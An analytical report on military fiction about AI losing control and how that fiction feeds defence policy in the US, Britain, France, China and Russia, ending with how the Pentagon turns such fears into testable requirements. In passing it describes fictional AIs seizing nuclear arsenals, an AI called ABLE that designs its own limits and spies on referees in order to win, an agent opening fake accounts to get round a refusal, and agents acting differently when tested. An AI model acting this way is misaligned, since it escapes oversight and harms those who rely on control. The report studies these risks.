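| *Fail-Safe* (novel 1962, film 1964) | An equipment fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow, and their crews have orders to ignore a late recall. The president has New York bombed to convince the Soviets that it was an accident. | Malfunction and escalation |
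| *WarGames* (film, 1983) | A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, which officers mistake for a Soviet attack. The computer then tries to launch real missiles. | Malfunction and escalation |
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | The United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make humanity obey. | Autonomous goal pursuit |
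| *The Terminator* (film, 1984) | A defence network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. | Autonomous goal pursuit |
| *Mission: Impossible* (films, 2023 and 2025) | An AI called the Entity turns on its makers and sinks a submarine. In the later film it seizes nuclear arsenals. | Autonomous goal pursuit |
| *Ghost Fleet* (novel, 2015) | Infected microchips and attacks on satellites cripple American forces, and China occupies Hawaii. | Adversary takeover |
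| *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* (game, 2012) | A terrorist hijacks the American drone fleet and turns it on cities. | Adversary takeover |

The labels are approximate, and *WarGames* could fit three of them. It begins with an intruder, then shows officers nearly retaliating against an attack that isn't happening, and ends with a computer that keeps playing to win while its owners try to stop it.

*Colossus* comes closest to what AI-safety researchers fear. Its computer is supposed to prevent war and does so by threatening to fire on anyone who disobeys. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone resembles Colossus more than the network in *The Terminator*, because it too pursues an objective that people gave it.

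### How a commissioned story is made

The Army Cyber Institute, a US Army research centre at West Point, uses "threatcasting" to explore what an enemy might be able to do in ten years. In this process, people from different fields imagine future threats and plan against them. *A Widening Attack Plain*, the description of a talk at the hackers' conference ShmooCon, outlines a session from August 2016. The institute brought together people from government, business and universities, and gave them material from technical research, social science, economics, expert interviews and "even a little science fiction".

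A writer then turns the results into a story. The Army calls this "science fiction prototyping". Information Professionals Association's *Army Cyber Institute Employs Comic Books to Promote Discourse* quotes the Army's request for a contractor, which explains the term as using stories, films and comics to explore "the implications of futuristic technologies". The Army Cyber Institute turned to Brian David Johnson, a futurist who runs the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University. (He is not the Johnson who wrote on inadvertent escalation.) He worked with professional artists and wrote short graphic novels about invented countries.

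The institute wanted the books as teaching tools, according to Inverse's *These Army graphic novels predict the future of cyber warfare*. Each ends with questions for the reader. Johnson's *Hero*, about a tiny robot spy that helps foil a chemical attack, is followed by questions about how soldiers could protect themselves if an enemy used such machines, and whether they might one day trust algorithms to decide "without humans in the loop". An instructor can put these questions to a class that would not read a research paper on the subject.

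The US Marine Corps had service members write the stories for its Science Fiction Futures workshop. Marine Corps Warfighting Lab's *Notes from the Edge* states, "We did not contract writers to conjure a series of stories." The Corps chose 18 participants from 72 applicants, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Marines among them ranged from lance corporals to officers. The participants worked in three groups, each led by a published author, and based their plots on the Corps' official forecast for 2030 to 2045.

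The workshop produced three stories. An organiser quoted in Marine Corps Base Quantico's *Narrative of the future developed at Science Fiction Futures Workshop* said the Corps would use them to build scenarios for wargames, experiments and decisions about the size and shape of its forces. Marine Corps Times' *Marines study sci-fi to plan for future battlefield needs* (2017) reported that one brigadier general wanted every Marine concept to open with a short story. These are statements of intent and don't show that a story changed any decision.

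France has the most elaborate arrangement, the Red Team Défense, which its armed forces ministry (Ministère des Armées) created in 2019. According to the ministry's *Menaces du futur* (2023), Université PSL, a Paris university, recruits independent science-fiction authors and illustrators and pairs them with researchers. The defence innovation agency, the general staff, the arms procurement directorate and the directorate for strategy oversee them jointly. Some of their scenarios are secret.

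The military side also has a "Blue Team" that stays in constant contact with the writers. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the team is meant to steer the writers towards useful subjects and keep them in touch with reality, without controlling or censoring them. In practice, steering may be hard to distinguish from controlling, since the people who choose the subjects also choose which failures the writers imagine.

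The French army's centre for doctrine and command teaching (CDEC, 2022) used one of the Red Team's scenarios in a research note on how intelligence services could work if people lived in "safe spheres", or closed bubbles of information. The note draws on an interview with a researcher attached to the Red Team and compares the scenario with technology already in use.

Cole and Singer have done most to turn the practice into a method with rules. Their *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* bans "vaporware", so any technology in a story must already exist or be in development. It limits stories to a generation or two ahead, because predictions beyond that are close to magic. Writers should interview experts and read the research, then list their sources in endnotes so that a sceptical reader can check what is real. Plans in the story must go wrong, as they do in war.

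| Programme | Who writes | What the plot rests on | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Cyber Institute | A futurist, with artists | Threatcasting workshops | About 10 years |
| US Marine Corps | Service members, with novelists as coaches | An official forecast | 15 to 30 years |
| Red Team Défense | Science-fiction authors and illustrators | Advice from scientists and the Blue Team | 10 to 40 years |
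| Cole and Singer | The two authors | Research and interviews, often with endnotes | A generation or two at most |

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised the United States on cybersecurity, opened its 182-page report of 2020 with a story by the pair instead of the usual preface. The commission wanted Congress to act on the report and feared that nobody would read it, so the story takes the viewpoint of a congressional aide after a series of devastating cyberattacks. Singer's list of his work, *Useful Fiction*, includes stories for the US intelligence community, Marine special operations forces and the Australian Defence Force.

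### Tanks that stop and drones that collide

Johnson's *Silent Ruin* (second edition, 2018) is about a war in 2027 between NATO and the fictional country of Razkavia. Both sides are training near a border when their front-line robots "deviate from their submitted plans" and engage each other. Razkavian drones jam the American observation drones, and crewed tanks go forward to find out what has happened. A faulty patch to NATO's tracking software lets Razkavian hackers disable some of the tanks, so that guns won't fire and one tank can only drive in circles. The story ends with Razkavian forces closing in on an American consulate.

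The robots' deviation starts the war, but Johnson never explains it. Perhaps their software had a fault, each side's machines reacted to the other's, or somebody had tampered with them. The afterword is about protecting tanks from hackers, and none of its questions concerns the robots that started the fighting. A class could therefore discuss adversary takeover at length without ever discussing what caused the war.

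Dstl's "The AI of Beresford bridge" is closer to autonomous goal pursuit. A British major, James Junod, commands the enemy side in a wargame and hands his force to ABLE, an AI that began as a creative tool at a video game studio. When the limits on ABLE make it harder to win, he lets it design its own. ABLE promotes an inexperienced corporal to command a weapons company, for reasons it cannot explain to people. It makes its own drones collide above a command post, because air defences can't track falling wreckage. It also collects personal data on everyone in the exercise, including the referees, to predict what they will do. ABLE wins easily, and later that day a brigadier calls Junod in to explain himself.

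ABLE never resists an order, and nobody tries to stop it. An officer deliberately loosens its limits. This counts as a loss of control because ABLE then does things that neither he nor his superiors foresaw, all of which help it to win. Any commander who tells an agent to win and leaves the rest unspecified runs the same risk.

The title complicates the moral. According to the collection's preface, the real Battle of Beresford Bridge was a 1934 British tank exercise whose lessons senior officers ignored and the German army used. The parallel likens ABLE to the tank, and the brigadier who worries about privacy and broken rules to the officers who failed to see the future. Readers may well conclude that the danger lies in adopting such an AI too slowly.

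Two other Dstl stories describe enemy action. In "A glimmer of hope", an enemy with quantum computers breaks all of NATO's encryption, and a British squad's drone flies into the squad's own robot. An officer wants everyone off the network but has to run from trench to trench to tell them, because orders travel over the network too. "Silent skies" is written as a newspaper report on a drone attack that kills more than 300 people in London in 2040. The attackers used their own drones and took over ordinary cargo and delivery drones. An expert in the report suspects that the traffic system wrongly classified a few drones as harmless and then applied the same mistake to hundreds.

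### Do insiders prefer hijackers?

Works by people close to the armed forces seem to lean towards hijacking. Six works here by such writers involve losing control of military machines or of the computing that governments depend on: *Ghost Fleet*, *Silent Ruin* and four of the Dstl stories. An enemy causes the loss in four of the six. The exceptions are the supplier in "A model peace" and ABLE. In the films, by contrast, a machine turns on its owners in *Colossus*, *The Terminator* and the *Mission: Impossible* series, and only *WarGames* centres on a hacker.

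The sample is much too small to establish a rule. Cole and Singer wrote five of the six insider works, and Singer advised the developers of *Black Ops II*, so the pattern may reflect the interests of two men. There are exceptions on each side. D. F. Jones, who wrote the novel *Colossus*, had been a Royal Navy officer. Hollywood has also made films about hijacked weapons, such as *GoldenEye* (1995), in which criminals take over a satellite. The three American officers who imagined a "flash war" in 2018 blamed neither a hijacker nor a rebellious machine.

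If the difference is real, insiders may still consider rebellion possible. A rule against vaporware favours stories about hijacking, because people have jammed drones for years and Iran claimed to have captured one this way in 2011. An army that commissions a story about hacked tanks can also respond with better software and training, whereas it is harder to say what a tank battalion should do about an AI that rebels. Films have their own reason to choose rebellion, since they need a villain who can sustain a two-hour plot.

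The published French scenarios don't fit either pattern. Of the two from 2023, one is about a race for resources in space that ends in sabotage and war, and the other is about implants that give civilians instant military skills. One scenario in the Ministère des Armées' *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (2022) is about a loss of control, but over engineered nature rather than AI.

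### *WarGames* and a presidential directive

The best-documented case of a film influencing security policy is *WarGames*. President Ronald Reagan watched it at his Camp David retreat on 4 June 1983, the weekend of its release, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, he put down his notes and told them the plot, MEL Magazine recounts. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

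Vessey had the question investigated. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, the reply came a week later: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." About 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes its call for a "comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

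The government's own specialists already knew about the danger that the film brought to the president's attention. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the defence research institute RAND, had warned for more than a decade that outsiders could break into any computer connected to a telephone line. SlashFilm's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* reports that the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had consulted Ware, who convinced them that their plot was sound.

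Nearly all these accounts rely on one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, so they amount to a single piece of evidence. It is fairly good evidence, since the book names the people present and reports the question and the reply. The fifteen months before the directive left time for other influences, and it might eventually have been issued without the film. *WarGames* most likely brought a problem that specialists already knew about to the president's attention.

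The directive put the National Security Agency (NSA), a spy agency barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing computers across government, business and private life. Kaplan (2016) identifies the directive's main author as Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the NSA and a former analyst there. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, got the Computer Security Act of 1987 passed to override the directive. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, the act left the NSA with control of military computers only.

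Much of *WarGames* is about a computer that can't tell a game from a war and won't stop, but Reagan asked, in New America's fuller version of his question, whether someone could "break into our most sensitive computers". Vessey could give that question to people who already worked on it, and the result was a directive about intruders. Nobody appears to have asked whether the military should rely on a computer like the one in the film.

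### Biden and the Entity

The evidence is weaker for President Joe Biden, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported this for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order* on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

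Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. Boak and O'Brien also describe months of meetings, including two cabinet meetings that covered AI and two meetings of the president's science advisers. One of Biden's sessions on AI took place in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in July. Boak and O'Brien link the order's section on labelling AI-generated content to the fake images and cloned voices that Biden had seen and heard, but they don't link any part of the order to the film.

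Other outlets made stronger claims. Fortune (2023) wrote two days later that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Military.com ran the headline *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023). Both relied on Reed's remark. The film may well have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but nothing in the record shows that the order would have been different without it.

### An experiment on killer robots

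In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the influence of science fiction on a larger group. Campaigners for a ban call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter explain their study on Good Authority, a political science website.

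Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents reported which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion, and the other half answered them afterwards. They also tested whether the words "killer robots" changed people's answers.

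| Possible influence | Result |
|---|---|
| Calling the weapons "killer robots" | No significant effect |
| Answering questions about films first, whole sample | No significant effect |
| Having seen a lot of science fiction | More opposition to autonomous weapons |
| Answering questions about films first, heavy viewers only | Stronger opposition |

The result for the label matches an earlier survey by Carpenter, who concluded that people find killer robots frightening in themselves, whatever anyone calls them. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, most gave moral or practical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

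The survey randomized only the order and wording of its questions. People chose what to watch, so heavy viewing may lead to opposition, opposition may lead to heavy viewing, or a third factor such as age may explain both. A sample of 1,000 also gives only about 500 people in each half, so a difference in opposition of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, and the survey might have missed a small effect on the general public. The estimate for heavy viewers is even less precise because there were fewer of them.

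The respondents were members of the public, not officials. A general who has read *Ghost Fleet* and discussed it with colleagues has had far more contact with its argument than someone who once saw *The Terminator*. If anything, the finding that only devoted fans react suggests that to affect opinions, armed forces would need to use fiction repeatedly, as a staff college course might.

Cole and Singer claim much more for stories. They cite research by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave on "synthetic experiences", and hold that such experiences can influence policymakers at least as much as academic work does. They report that their own *Ghost Fleet* brought invitations to brief more than 75 military and government organisations, and that an admiral lost sleep over one of its scenarios, which led to an investigation to fix the weakness it described. New Lines Magazine's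 *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* lists their further claims, including changes to military training and a $3.6 billion programme for uncrewed ships named after the novel. The briefings are good evidence of interest. The name is weak evidence of influence, because "ghost fleet" was already a common term for mothballed warships, and a navy can name a programme after a novel without having got the idea from it.

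### Does the fiction sell technology?

Commissioned fiction can work as an advertisement for military technology. In Johnson's *Dark Hammer*, American troops face heavy losses in a city until a secret cyber weapon lets a lieutenant break through the enemy's lines. In the afterword, readers are asked how the Army can make such weapons commonplace. Although autonomous weapons start the war in *Silent Ruin*, it includes a warning from an American officer that the United States may hesitate over such weapons but "our adversaries will take every opportunity to outpace us". Cole and Singer's *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026), written for US Special Operations Command, follows special forces who use "the emerging suite of technologies that will soon be at hand".

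The writers also have commercial interests. When Cole and Singer set out their rules in 2020, Cole was a consultant to SparkCognition, an AI company. They now run Useful Fiction, whose clients include the Pentagon, NATO and large corporations. These interests don't make their stories wrong, but a firm that depends on repeat orders has little reason to write a story in which a programme the customer favours turns out to be a mistake.

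Advocates of useful fiction reply to critics that good examples contain plenty of failure. Cole and Singer reject plots in which "Everything goes according to plan", and "A glimmer of hope" depicts a bleak British rout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) cites a journalist who defended the US Army's graphic novels on similar grounds, noting that American forces "don't end up scoring neat victories" in them. Natalie Vanatta of the Army Cyber Institute described the institute's mission as preventing "strategic surprise for the Army".

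This answers a charge of flattery better than a charge of salesmanship, because a story of defeat can promote a weapon as well as a story of victory can. The Marines in "A glimmer of hope" lose because the enemy has quantum computers and they don't, and the war turns in their favour once allied scientists copy a captured one. A reader would reasonably conclude that Britain should invest in quantum computing. To teach the opposite lesson, a story would have to show the customer's own new system causing the disaster, and among the stories here only "The AI of Beresford bridge" comes close.

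Critics also worry that fiction narrows the imagination, and that Hollywood's rebellious machines draw attention away from likelier dangers. Young and Carpenter cite Ed Finn's argument in The New York Times that stories about killer robots are "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence how people decide such systems should work. A Military.com article from January 2026, *Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, illustrates the problem. It compares the Pentagon's AI with the film's villain, reassures readers that the Pentagon has no single AI commander, and only then discusses what it considers the real risk, which is many modest systems shaping decisions faster than people can oversee them.

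Useful fiction can be criticised for the opposite fault, sticking too closely to what already exists. In 2015 the rule against vaporware would have excluded a story about an AI agent that opens fake accounts to get round a person's refusal, but it would allow the same story after the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test in July 2026. The rule keeps the technology realistic, but it also prevents writers from describing a new kind of failure until somebody has started to build the machine that could cause it.

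*The French army's Red Team program*, a scholarly study, also questions the exercise, examining what drawbacks a deliberately paradoxical vision of the future might have for an organisation that values efficiency and pragmatism. It treats the programme as a bet that describing a bad future helps to prevent it. Cole and Singer say much the same of their own work, whose use may lie in "what it prevents". Such a claim is hard to check, because if hackers never stop NATO's tanks, *Silent Ruin* may have helped, or the attack may never have been likely.

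In War Room's *I don't write science fiction so I can predict the future*, Cole says he writes to understand the future better. In February 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a collection that looks much further ahead, *Creative Futures*, for which science-fiction authors worked with defence experts on scenarios reaching as far as 2122. These include AI that makes life-and-death decisions and wars between autonomous machines. "If we only plan for what seems likely today, we will be blindsided tomorrow", the ministry's chief scientific adviser, Tim Dafforn, says in Dstl's *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology*. Authors writing about 2122 can imagine failures that no laboratory could yet produce, but they cannot cite sources for them that a sceptical general could check.

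## Loss of control in Chinese and Russian military writing

A Chinese officer has made the comparison with *The Terminator* that American officers usually reject. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway", and that the catastrophe in the film could come true. The Chinese word translated as "runaway", *shikong*, also means "loss of control".

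Jiang was criticising a rival, so his answer is weak evidence of what worries his own armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese officers and specialists have written at greater length for one another, and they share most Western worries about malfunction, enemy interference and escalation. But the PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, which affects who is supposed to stay in control.

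### What *shikong* covers

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing (CISS) have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Each side writes its own glossary so the other can see what it means by each term. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and defined nine of them. Definitions of "loss of control" followed about a year later.

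Brookings (2024) added the American definition to its glossary in January 2026. The definition covers situations in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" and lists misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. This is close to how AI-safety researchers use the term.

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and proposed that loss of control occurs when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

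The first alternative makes the Chinese definition wider. A drone that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one has failed to do what people intended, so the mistake counts as *shikong* even if the operator could have recalled the drone. The American definition would probably exclude this mistake. Li's entry also includes terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear or chemical weapons, although the AI is doing what its user wants. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* could therefore mean anything from a targeting error to a leak of dangerous knowledge.

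Li suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act. By analogy, a commander who planned a drone operation might have overall control of the drones without having effective control of a strike that nobody ordered. Both tests were made for groups of people who can make their own decisions, rather than for weapons.

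Li's description of a rebellious AI comes from China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework warns that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. Directive 3000.09 contains nothing as explicit about AI pursuing its own goals.

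But the framework is a civilian document and is not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that its main audience is domestic, which makes it more likely to reflect real concerns than a document written for diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The framework's remedies for extreme situations include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". However, loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks it lists, and the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been political censorship.

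### What China tells other governments

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for weapons to be "under human control" and for efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". Taken literally, the second phrase would rule out any drone whose link an enemy can jam, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not rule out such drones. But the paper calls only for "efforts" and does not describe any rules that the PLA follows.

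Escalation is more prominent in the Chinese paper than in the American directive. The paper's first recommendation is that major powers should not seek "absolute military advantage" and should prevent miscalculation. It also warns against the "premature use" of risky technologies, while the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on the risk of moving too slowly. The paper covers malfunction by calling for reliable technology, and touches on adversary takeover mainly through data security. It doesn't mention machines with aims of their own.

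Jiang's March 2026 statement differs slightly between English and Chinese. The English version says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version has no such clause and says only that people should take the leading role in military uses of AI. A translator may have added the familiar wording from 2021, but foreign readers still got a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did.

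### What Chinese officers read

The *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles. The number mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and the number of these stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 to 153. Most of the second increase came from the growth in AI coverage, since the share of AI articles that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. The newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so Lim's keyword search can show what the PLA is willing to say in print but cannot show what its officers think.

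Machines can still make many decisions when humans keep final authority. DT Next, an Indian news site, quotes a *PLA Daily* article that favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Under that model, a drone could perhaps choose when to fire if a person had planned the attack. The American standard of appropriate human judgment allows machines similar discretion.

In July 2025 the newspaper warned that widespread use of humanoid combat robots "could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", as quoted in Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. The article's three writers said that such robots "clearly violate" the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. But any robot built to kill enemy soldiers violates that law even when it works as intended. The writers were worried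 about accidents, legal charges and moral condemnation, and they called for ethical and legal research.

By 2026 the newspaper sounded more eager. Two days after that summer's World Humanoid Robot Games, it urged researchers to move technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants", according to OODA Loop's *China readies humanoid robots for combat*. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots are being prepared for combat* notes that Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit.

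Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the *PLA Daily* in 2025, comes much closer to the fears of AI-safety researchers. Both men work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They ask whether people could control an AGI that surpassed them, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent.

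Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma. If a state does not let AGI fire its weapons, they deter an enemy much less, but if it does, it hands life-and-death decisions to a machine. The players in RAND's 2020 wargame faced a milder version of this dilemma when they gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve. Rong and Hu insist that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values, without explaining how. They also want officers to prepare for a surprise AGI attack by an enemy. The article's English translator found no follow-up to it, and reports that PLA writing on AI moved on to practical matters such as procurement.

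Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 the *PLA Daily* called AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, a "severe threat". The warning concerned software that officers might already be using. A commander who favours one plan might get a distorted assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. Human approval is a poor safeguard against this because the advice matches what the person approving it already believes.

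Specialist journals discuss a wider range of failures. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them and defence-industry researchers wrote 16. Concerns in the articles included cybersecurity, communications in intense fighting, and untrustworthy AI that might hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a war. The articles may understate current concern because they predate today's AI agents and passed through state censorship.

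In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* (2024), Bresnick argues that Chinese experts fear AI will make military crises harder for Beijing "to control and benefit from". A government that deliberately raises tension needs to be able to stop, and fast automated systems could prevent it from doing so.

Other Chinese authors are less worried. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University argued in 2018 that robots could make escalation easier to manage, since great powers could fight each other with machines in deserts or at sea. It also cites a 2021 book by Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, which predicts that in the distant future AGI will command entire formations and decide independently how to fight. Hu and Sun present this as the mature stage of AI warfare, though an AI-safety researcher might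 call it a loss of control.

### The Party's control of the army

Like other armies, China's wants its weapons to obey the chain of command, which ends with the Party's leader, Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission. A machine that attacked without orders would therefore deprive the Party of a decision about war. So would an officer who accepted whatever the machine recommended, though less visibly. The Party can promote, indoctrinate or purge that officer, but it can't control an algorithm in these ways.

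The *PLA Daily* seldom makes this argument openly. In Lim's search, operational reasons for keeping commanders in charge outnumbered reasons about Party control by more than 20 to one. The newspaper mostly argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim cautions that professional and political arguments overlap in the PLA, so an article about a commander's responsibility may also be meant to defend officers against political interference.

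Distrust of officers can also be a reason to rely on machines. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, PLA leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. Lim cites Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied thousands of procurement requests and similarly think China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Machines that carry out Xi's plans without going through officers he doubts might strengthen his control, as long as the machines work.

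The question became more pressing on 24 January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most senior and experienced commanders. Only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats are still filled, one of them by Xi. Lim argues that these purges could corrupt the AI meant to make up for them. An officer who has watched superiors disappear may report that a unit is ready when it isn't. Planning software would then draw on the false report and recommend an attack that the unit cannot carry out.

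False reports from officers who are afraid to tell the truth would taint the data without any enemy involvement, so better cybersecurity would not prevent the problem. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to the quality or handling of data, but none that connected bad data with officers' fear of telling the truth. The authorities know that false reporting happens, since new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim documents no case of such reports misleading an AI system, and targeting software that relies on sensors would be much less exposed to them.

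### Russia and foreign technology

There is less public evidence on Russia, and English readers get much of it from Western summaries of military journals. Puranen and Kukkola draw heavily on *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the defence ministry's journal. They find that Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command. These authors acknowledge ethical risks, expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and usually reject the idea of "terminator" androids.

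CNAS (2024) describes a Russian military view that people must stay "firmly in the loop" for now but that machines will eventually replace them in military operations. A Russian military journal article, translated in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), argues that military AI is developing far faster than the law.

Russian authors give more attention to dependence on other countries. Official strategy treats domestic AI as essential to Russia's technological independence, and military scholars warn that falling behind in AI would endanger its sovereignty. Yet Puranen and Kukkola observe that Russia increasingly relies on Chinese technology. This risk resembles supplier denial, except that Russia's supplier is a foreign country.

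### Where the accounts agree

| Failure mode | American and British policy | Chinese sources | Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The main concern | A common concern, including friendly fire and sycophancy | Present, mostly as ethical and technical risk |
| Adversary takeover | A main concern in weapons policy | Common in specialist journals | Present, often as part of information warfare |
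| Machine-speed escalation | Minor in weapons policy | Prominent in diplomacy and journals | Present, mainly as a threat to nuclear stability |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Mostly indirect | Explicit in a civilian framework and one notable *PLA Daily* article | Little sign of it |
| Supplier denial | Prominent in the United States since 2026 | Little sign of it | Prominent as dependence on foreign technology |

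Malfunction and adversary takeover appear in all the countries' texts. Only the United States has had a public fight with one of its own AI companies over military use. Openly refusing the government would be far more dangerous for a Chinese or Russian company, so the lack of similar complaints from Beijing and Moscow doesn't mean their armed forces depend less on suppliers.

China's messages to foreigners and to its own officers largely match on human control but match less well on restraint. The foreign ministry's paper opposes the pursuit of absolute military advantage, while Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, as Bresnick reports. In March 2026 Jiang answered a question that cited American use of AI against Iran as a cause for alarm. Six weeks later, according to Liu (2026), the *PLA Daily*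 called the same war a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

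## From imagined failures to procurement and oversight rules

China's foreign ministry calls for human control of weapons but doesn't describe any rules its armed forces follow. The United States publishes its rules in more detail, so readers can trace how a fear of losing control, expressed in a policy document, affects a weapon. The fear changes the weapon only if someone turns it into a requirement that engineers can meet and testers can check.

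### How a fear becomes a requirement

Suppose the US Navy wants an armed patrol boat that can choose its own targets, and officials fear that the boat will keep attacking after an enemy jams its link. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended limits to break off or ask its operator. That rule is too general to build from, so the office running the programme writes a requirement with a number in it. If the boat hears nothing from its operator for 60 seconds, it must stop firing and sail to a set point.

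The contract requires the supplier to deliver that behaviour, along with logs that prove it and software that the Navy can update. Testers then cut the link thirty times and watch what the boat does. Senior officials use the results to decide whether the Navy may field the boat. At sea, crews report failures, and testers examine the boat again if its software or the enemy's jamming changes.

Each stage makes the fear more precise, but can also leave part of it out. The 60-second rule covers a link that goes silent, but not one on which the enemy replays an old order to attack. Thirty trials without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a boat that ignores a lost link nearly one time in ten. If the contract omits the logs, the Navy may have to rely on the supplier's account of what went wrong.

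Policy on AI is especially hard to turn into requirements. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI, the under secretary works with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that put the department's AI principles into practice. A tester can use a stopwatch to check whether a boat stops after 60 seconds, but it is much less clear what trial would show that its software is "governable".

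| Failure mode | Main requirement | Who checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Finish attacks within set limits or stop; pass realistic tests | The service buying the weapon, Pentagon engineers and, for some programmes, the operational test office | A public figure for acceptable risk |
| Adversary takeover | Cybersecurity, protection against tampering, repeated cyber tests | The same, plus the chief digital and AI officer | A mature way to check AI already in the field |
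| Machine-speed escalation | None of its own, though limits on time and area help | Commanders, through the rules of engagement | Tests of how opposing systems react to each other; agreed pauses |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Steerable and controllable AI; analysis of unexpected behaviour in weapons | The agency that adopts the AI | An accepted test, since an agent may behave differently when it recognises one |
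| Supplier denial | No company able to disable or degrade a system that forces depend on | Contracting officials | A technical check that the company lacks the means; a duty to warn of faults |

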